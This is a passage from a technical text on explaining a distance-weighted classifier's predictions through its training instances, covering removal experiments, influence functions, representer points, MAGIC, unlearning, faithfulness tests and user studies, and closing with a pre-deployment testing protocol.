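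For each test input, Su and colleagues removed training instances that agreed with the prediction until the prediction changed, then tried to shrink the removed set. They compared this with an earlier method that uses influence functions, explained below, to choose which instances to remove when the classifier is a logistic regression. They used two datasets in the comparison. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements, and e-SNLI tests whether a classifier can judge if one sentence follows from another.

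| Classifier on the embeddings | ToxiGen: predictions changed | ToxiGen: median number removed | e-SNLI: predictions changed | e-SNLI: median number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 78 |
| Clusters | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Logistic regression, earlier method | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,447 |

The medians cover only the successful removals. The 100% for nearest neighbours is guaranteed, since deleting every instance of the predicted class must change any vote, so the set sizes are more informative. A person who wanted to overturn a typical e-SNLI prediction would have to discredit 78 training examples, which is feasible but a lot of work. With clusters, they would have to discredit about a quarter of the dataset. The decision tree failed so often because the search considered only the instances in the input's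 own leaf, and most leaves contain too few instances of any other class. Su and colleagues attribute the earlier method's weak results to the imbalance between toxic and harmless statements in ToxiGen, and to the method being designed for two classes when e-SNLI has three.

They note that a large set can also be a good sign, because a prediction that stays the same after many instances are removed does not depend on a few bad ones.

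### Leaving the vote is not the same as retraining

All these results hold the embedding fixed, although the removed instance helped to shape it. When a DWAC is trained with batches of 128, each epoch uses an instance once as an input to classify and 127 times as a vote in classifying the others in its batch. Deleting its vote does not undo the changes these uses made to the network.

Retraining can therefore give a different answer from the removal formula. In the example, the formula gives the label B after the nearest instance is removed. Suppose that after retraining without this instance, the remaining A is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the input and the three B instances are at 0.9, 1.4 and 1.6. A's probability is then 0.51, and the label stays A. Su and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work, where they fine-tuned the embeddings on all the training data and did not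 change them after a removal.

Correcting an instance's label without retraining the network can make predictions worse. Suppose a sandal was labelled "shirt" during training, and the network learned to place it among the shirts. Once its label is changed to "shoe", it adds weight to the wrong class when the classifier predicts the labels of new shirts near it. If an instance's neighbours don't have the new label, deleting the instance is safer than relabelling it.

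### Estimating the effect of retraining

Influence functions estimate what retraining would do without actually retraining. The method comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a network trained on $n$ instances and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing instance $z$ shifts the best parameters by approximately $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)/n$, so the loss on a test input $z_t$ changes by about

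$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The estimate is positive if the two instances pull the parameters in similar directions after $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves. It assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition in practice. For ten million parameters, $H$ has $10^{14}$ entries, so programs have to approximate it.

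*Under the Influence* (2026) explains that the standard fixes for a non-convex loss change what the method estimates, so the result no longer matches the effect of leaving one instance out. The estimate is also sensitive to the randomness of retraining and tends to miss the effects of groups. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) attribute the group problem partly to the usual practice of adding single-instance scores. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, removing either copy changes little, but removing both may change a lot. The sum of support influences doesn't give a group's effect either. In the example, the influences of the two A instances sum to 0.73, yet removing both leaves A with a probability of zero. But the removal formula gives the exact result for a group when the shares of all its instances are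 subtracted at once.

Representer points answer a different question, namely how much each training instance contributes to the score of a softmax head. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, rewrite the score as a sum over training instances. The trick is a penalty on large parameters in the last layer. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the data, so the layer's parameters are a weighted sum of the training embeddings. With a penalty of $\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$ and the log loss, the score of class $k$ becomes

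$$\sum_i \alpha_{ik}\; h_i^\top h, \qquad \alpha_{ik} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_i=k]-p_{ik}}{2\lambda n}$$

where $h$ is here the vector that enters the last layer and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ on training instance $i$. This resembles a DWAC's vote, but the weights can be negative, and they depend on how badly the network fits each instance. An instance whose own class gets a probability of 0.6 has 40 times the coefficient of one with 0.99. In a DWAC, a perfectly classified instance votes as strongly as any other at the same distance.

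Those coefficients do not depend on the input, and a few large ones can dominate every list. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, show four test images of one class for which the method picked the same three training images in the same order. They also note that the method explains a last layer refitted with the penalty, and the chosen images changed with the penalty's strength. Their own version starts from the original layer and uses second derivatives, as influence functions do, and its lists differ from one test image to another. When they deliberately flipped 20–30% of the training labels, their version was slightly better than influence functions at finding the flipped ones.

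The most accurate recent method differentiates through the training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training instance a weight of 1 in the loss and treats the final network as a function of those weights. It starts from the loss on one test input and works backwards through every training update to compute the derivative of that loss with respect to each instance's weight. The predicted change in that loss from removing a group of instances is minus the sum of their derivatives.

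The predictions were tested by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions get worse as the removed share grows towards 20%, because they rely on derivatives, which describe only small changes.

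Ordinary retraining starts from new random parameters and shuffles the data differently, so it produces a different network even from the same data. Influence functions can at best predict the average result. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, and predicts how this particular network would have turned out with different training data. It requires smooth training, in which a small change to the weights has a small, regular effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that the validity of the scores depends on the recipe.

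Explaining one test input takes three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for CIFAR-10. At that rate, explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than 100 days. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing time by working backwards from weighted combinations of many test inputs and approximately reconstructing the individual results. For the same number of backward runs, its estimates were better than those of the existing alternatives on an image network and a small language model.

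| Method | Question it answers | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Support influence | How does the loss change if an instance loses its vote and the embedding stays? | Exact |
| Representer points | How much does each instance contribute to a score of the refitted last layer? | Exact for the refitted layer |
| Influence functions | How would the loss change, on average, if one retrained without the instance? | Often poor for neural networks |
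| MAGIC | How would the loss of this network change if the same training run had lacked a few instances? | Close for small removals |

One could apply MAGIC's approach to a DWAC by giving each training instance a weight that scales both its contribution to training and its final vote. The derivative of a prediction with respect to that weight would then split into an effect through the vote and an effect through the embedding. The second effect would measure what support influence leaves out for that prediction.

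### When a fixed embedding closes the gap

If an instance was not used to train the network, it affects predictions only through its vote. Retraining without it would produce the same embedding, so the removal formula gives the exact effect of retraining. Geirhos and colleagues propose training the encoder on public images and adding private images only to the stored set that votes. A hospital could then honour a patient's withdrawal of consent by deleting the patient's scans from that set. Geirhos and colleagues note that removing the scans' influence remains difficult if the encoder was trained on them.

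The condition is hard to meet, because a pretrained encoder may have seen some of the same images, and a kernel width tuned on an instance depends on it. The arrangement can also reduce accuracy, as the comparison on frozen embeddings showed. Training a linear projection for the vote recovers some of that accuracy, but the projection learns from the voting instances, so removing one from the vote is again not the same as retraining without it. However, the projection is small enough that one can retrain it without the instance and measure the difference.

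Another compromise is to train the embedding on one part of the data and let both parts vote. Removal is then exact for the second part, but the network is trained on fewer instances. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, use a similar division in an image classifier. A frozen encoder, which they can train on separate data, finds the stored images nearest to the new input. Each stored image has its own learned vector, and a second network takes the vectors of the nearest images as input along with the new image. Deleting an image means deleting its vector. The second network still trains on every image, so Laguna and colleagues describe the separation as a tendency of the design and not a formal guarantee. They test it with attacks designed to detect whether an image was in the training set.

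## Testing whether the explanations are faithful and help people

Offering a list of training instances as an explanation implies that those instances produced the prediction, that they resemble the input in ways that matter for the task, and that seeing them helps people make better decisions. A DWAC guarantees the first claim for its complete list. The other two need experiments, and the evidence for both is mixed.

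### Checking the list against the computation

If an explanation lists every training instance with its weight, the weight shares of each class should add up to that class's predicted probability, to within rounding error. A shortened list only approximates the prediction, though in the datasets Card and colleagues used, the nearest instance alone usually gave the same label as the full weighted vote.

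The list of training instances should also depend on what the network learned. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, borrowed a test for this from research on saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels of an image. They ranked the training instances by similarity to a test input, first with a trained network and then with the same network given random parameters. If the rank correlation is near 1, the explanation depends little on training.

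Distances between raw inputs fail this test because they don't depend on the network. Distances computed over all hidden layers also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on handwritten digits and on a table of vehicles. Distances in the last hidden layer passed on all six datasets. A DWAC measures distance at the end of the network, so it will probably pass too. The test takes only one extra pass of the training data through an untrained network.

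### Whether the listed instances resemble the input

Wang and Sabuncu counted how many of the ten training images nearest to each test image had the same label as the test image. They did this for their voting network and for a softmax network, ranking the softmax network's images by Euclidean distance between features. The voting network had the higher share of matches. They attribute this to its training loss, which, unlike the softmax loss, explicitly pulls images of the same class together.

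This is a weak test of resemblance, because the networks are trained to do almost exactly what it measures, which is to give close neighbours matching labels. Wang and Sabuncu's voting networks were also more accurate on several datasets, which tends to raise the count of matching labels. A network with full class collapse, where all images of a class map to the same point, would score perfectly even though its ten images were an arbitrary draw from the class.

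Hanawa and colleagues designed two stricter tests. In the identical class test, the most similar training instance must have the label that the model predicted. In the identical subclass test, the experimenter randomly merges the original classes into two new ones, trains a model on the two, and checks whether the most similar instance comes from the same original class as the input. If the merged class "A" contains cats and frogs, a cat should get a cat. They ran both tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, ten times each with 500 test inputs, and found these average success rates:

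| Similarity measure | Same class | Same hidden subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean distance, all hidden layers | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine between loss gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last hidden layer is the closest counterpart to a DWAC's embedding. It is much better than raw inputs at finding the right class but no better at finding the right subclass. Learning to separate A from B evidently did not help the network, on average, to tell cats from frogs within A. Results varied a lot between runs and datasets (the standard deviations in the last column are mostly around 0.2), so small differences in that column are not meaningful.

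Influence functions did badly because a few training instances have extremely large gradients and rank highest for almost any input, much as hubs do in a nearest-neighbour search. Cosine similarity divides by the size of the gradient, which removes this effect.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, but part of its near-perfect score on the class test is built in. For a linear softmax classifier, the measure splits into two factors:

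$$\cos(r, r')\cdot\cos(x, x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are their predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from that of the labelled class. If the model calls a test image a cat, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for cat, dog and horse, then $r$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives a first factor of 0.98. A training dog with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gives −0.84, so it ranks below every cat that looks at all similar. Unlike a distance between embeddings, the measure uses the label of each training instance.

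It is debatable whether a similarity measure should always pass the class test. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people who read "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will conclude that the model is broken and stop using it, even when it is right. But in a weighted vote, a near neighbour with another label votes against the prediction, and hiding it removes a warning. Card and colleagues in effect ran the class test when they measured how often the nearest instance has the predicted label. The average over their nine datasets is 0.89, about the same as the 0.88 for last-layer distances in softmax networks, though on different datasets. They did not run the subclass test, which is more informative for a DWAC.

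The choice of layer for measuring similarity matters too. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on each of three image datasets, froze it, and took embeddings from each of its 20 convolutional layers. For each layer, they found the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and predicted by an unweighted vote among them, so the prediction is actually based on those neighbours.

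For a photograph of a blue car, early layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures. Middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, with headlights and wheels in similar places. The deepest layers retrieved vehicles in general, some of which looked unlike the test car. On CIFAR-10, the vote was as accurate as the original network with layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate with layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. Changing the number of neighbours had little effect by comparison.

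A DWAC can't switch layers after training because it votes with the final embedding, where Dong and colleagues' pictures suggest that visual resemblance is loosest. Showing neighbours from a middle layer while voting with the final one might look more convincing, but it would bring back the after-the-fact lookup that a DWAC is supposed to replace. To show middle-layer neighbours faithfully, a builder would have to train the weighted vote on that layer and accept whatever accuracy results.

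### User studies

Neither Card and colleagues nor Wang and Sabuncu ran a user study. The closest evidence comes from *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), which tested a vote among unweighted neighbours on 709 online participants.

Each participant saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some saw only this, while others also saw up to five training images. After passing a short qualifying round, participants judged 30 photographs from a pool in which the classifier was wrong on half. About 60 people tested each display on ImageNet photographs, and about 60 others tested each on photographs of 200 bird species.

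The plain neighbour display showed the five nearest neighbours with the winning label, after 20 neighbours had voted. The other displays came from a classifier that takes the 50 nearest images and re-ranks them by comparing small patches. For each important patch of the input, such as a beak, it finds the matching patch in the training image, then adds up the similarity of the five best pairs. One group saw the images with the matching patches marked, and another saw the same images without the marks.

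| Display | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours re-ranked by patches, no marks | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| Neighbours re-ranked by patches, patches marked | 77.2% | 69.7% |

On ImageNet, where people already know most of the objects, participants who saw no explanation did best. The groups are not directly comparable, though, because each judged a different classifier's answers and therefore different mistakes. Only the last two rows hold the images and labels constant. There, marking the patches helped by four points on unfamiliar birds and made no significant difference on familiar objects. A second patch method gave the same pattern, with a gain of 3.5 points on birds.

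The plain neighbour images made people worse at spotting wrong labels on birds. People who saw them rejected only 33% of the wrong labels, compared with 41% with no explanation and 53% with marked patches. In one case, all four people who saw plain neighbours accepted a classifier error involving a flycatcher, while all three who saw marked patches rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours look like the input whether or not the label is right, and that the plain neighbours were less varied and so contained less evidence against the label. The display probably contributed too, because it left out every neighbour that had voted for another class and reflected those votes only in a lower confidence figure.

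Plain neighbours also led people to accept more correct labels: about 96%, against 90% without an explanation and 86% with marked patches. The best display therefore depends on how often the classifier errs. Half the labels in the study were wrong, but the bird classifiers are right about 85% of the time. If people kept accepting and rejecting at the same rates, they would judge 87% of labels correctly with plain neighbours, 83% with no explanation and 81% with marked patches. Accepting every label would score 85%. Plain neighbours would give the highest overall accuracy, but people would still accept two thirds of the wrong labels, so this display is a poor choice if the person is there to catch errors.

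Other studies have reached different conclusions. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to think aloud while making decisions with AI help on two prediction tasks. Explanations that listed important features did not improve decisions and made people follow the AI more when it was wrong. Examples led to better decisions than features did, and helped people and AI together do better than either alone. This is the most encouraging result for example-based explanations, but it mainly compares examples with features, whereas the bird study compared examples with no explanation.

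People may also follow a prediction more simply because it comes with an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2026 experiment with 6,400 trials, participants made predictions from census and student records with AI advice. They followed the advice significantly more often when a language model added a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The most persuasive wording did not increase this further, and reliance seemed to taper off. These explanations contained no training examples, but the result is a reason to include a control group that sees a plausible but uninformative explanation.

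*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the participants with multimodal language models. One of its prompts tells the model to act as a study participant and gives it a prediction about a census record, along with the two nearest training records, their true labels, and the labels the classifier gave them. Showing both labels would also be useful in displays for people, since it reveals when the classifier was wrong about a similar case. Simulated participants can help a builder discard bad displays cheaply, but the final choice still requires testing with people.

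None of these experiments showed people a kernel-weighted list with kernel values and weight shares, so they apply to a DWAC only by analogy. The closest analogue is the plain neighbour display, with which people did worst at catching errors on birds. Kernel values might help, because a low value indicates a poor match, and an unweighted list gives no such indication. A study of ordinary size could settle whether people notice and use this information.

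### Why the network finds two instances alike

The main objection to explanations by training instances is that they leave out which features made the model treat the instances as similar. A list that puts sunflowers beside a Barberton daisy, for example, does not show whether the model matched them by colour, shape or background. Card and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, object that the Nadaraya-Watson head does not explain why it treats images as similar. They add that its weights always sum to 1, so some training image will look similar enough whatever the input. The class support answers the second objection because it shows when every kernel value is low. The first is harder to answer, and there are several partial replies.

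**Attention weights.** The attention weights in Card and colleagues' text network are easy to inspect, but they show only which words influenced a sentence's embedding, not which words made two embeddings close. The network embeds each sentence separately, so the attention on a sentence's words is the same no matter which sentence it is compared with.

Deleting a word, as with the Drupal question, or covering a patch of an image tests more directly whether that part matters to the match between a test input and a training instance. If covering the heel of the test boot lowered its kernel value with the nearest training boot from 0.972 to 0.607, the heel would evidently matter to the match. The weight shares are also worth checking, because they and the prediction barely change if the covered boot moves away from all other boots equally and no other class is near.

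Gradients look like a cheaper way to get the same answer, but they fail in the most important case. The gradient of the log kernel value with respect to the training input $x_i$ is

$$\nabla_{x_i}\log w(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,J_i^\top\,(h-h_i)$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the embedding $h_i$ with respect to that input. When the two embeddings nearly coincide, $h-h_i$ is nearly zero and so is the gradient, so the best matches would get almost blank maps. This follows from the shape of the kernel, which is flat at its peak.

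**Networks that trace similarity to pixels.** SIC replaces the ordinary layers of an image network with B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and respond strongly only when their input points in the same direction as their weights. For any one image, the whole computation then reduces to a single matrix multiplied by the image, so the output is a sum of contributions from individual pixels. The classifier picks three real training images per class by clustering, compares the input with them, and adds up the similarities. A user sees those images, their scores, and maps of the pixels that contributed in each.

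The maps revealed faults in a network trained on everyday photographs. In one training image for "person", much of the contribution came from two ceiling lights, which the network had apparently mistaken for eyes. In one for "monitor", some of the contribution came from the keyboard.

On Stanford Dogs, SIC classified 83.5% of images correctly, compared with 85.2% for a Nadaraya-Watson head and 87.2% for an ordinary network. On chest X-rays, the three scored 79.1%, 79.3% and 79.8% respectively. SIC adds up the similarity scores for each class without dividing by a total, as an average would. A training image's score is therefore not a share of a vote, but all classes can score low at once.

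Wolf and colleagues prove that the pixel contributions satisfy six formal requirements, such as adding up to the output. The proof treats the matrix as fixed, but covering a pixel changes the matrix, so the maps describe one computation exactly but only roughly predict what would happen if the image changed. Wolf and colleagues' test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts an experimenter can remove one by one, is consistent with this. SIC scored 0.97 out of 1 for completeness but 0.72 for how well the importance of a part predicted the effect of removing it, compared with 0.76 for BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately. They did not test whether the maps help people make better decisions.

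To find which parts of which training images matter for a prediction, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, score each training image by the gradient cosine and then differentiate that score with respect to the image's pixels. The resulting map for one training photograph of a person with a dog is centred on the person for one test image and on the dog for another.

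They tested the maps on CIFAR-10 by blanking out all but a chosen share of a training image's pixels, training for one more step on the result, and measuring the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.156 on average when they kept the 10% of pixels that the map ranked highest, and by 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage over random pixels held up to 60% of the pixels and was no longer significant at 70%.

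Their most useful case is a planted shortcut. They put a red square in the corner of every training photograph of a sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then mistook many unmarked sheep for cows. A saliency map of such a test image highlighted the sheep, since it could not highlight a missing square, but the map of the most influential training image highlighted the square.

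A DWAC's list might miss this fault. An unmarked sheep that the network takes for a cow probably lies near the cows, so its list would show cows, and the marked sheep would be too far away to appear. Bacha and George's method finds the marked sheep because it follows gradients through all the network's parameters instead of using distances in the embedding. But it does not decompose the vote, so a builder who suspects a shortcut should use both kinds of explanation.

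### A protocol before deployment

These tests are ordered from least to most work, and a failure in one is a reason to fix the display or the network before running the next.

1. **Recompute the prediction from the list.** Confirm on held-out inputs that the full shares give the probabilities. Then measure how often the part that users will see gives the same label, and set the length of the list accordingly.
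2. **Randomise the network.** Compare the ranking of training instances with the ranking from an untrained copy. If the correlation is high, the list mostly reflects raw similarity.
3. **Hide some classes.** Merge classes at random, retrain, and count how often the nearest instance comes from the input's original class. Compare the result with raw-input distance and with a random instance of the predicted class. If the embedding does no better than the random draw, users should see its lists as examples of a class and not as close matches.
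4. **Plant a shortcut.** Mark the training instances of one class, retrain, and give colleagues who don't know about the mark the lists for some errors. If they cannot find the cause, the lists alone will not reveal real shortcuts either.
5. **Run a user study with one classifier.** Give every group the same inputs and predictions. One group sees the prediction and its probability, one sees the weighted list with all labels, and one sees random training instances of the predicted class in the same layout. The third group separates the effect of the chosen instances from the effect of seeing any pictures at all.

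The user study should report separately how often people reject wrong predictions and how often they accept right ones, along with the accuracy that these rates imply at the classifier's real error rate. Participants should resemble the intended users, since the marked patches helped only on the unfamiliar task. Individual scores in the bird study had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so detecting a three-point difference between two groups with 80% power would take about 100 people per group.
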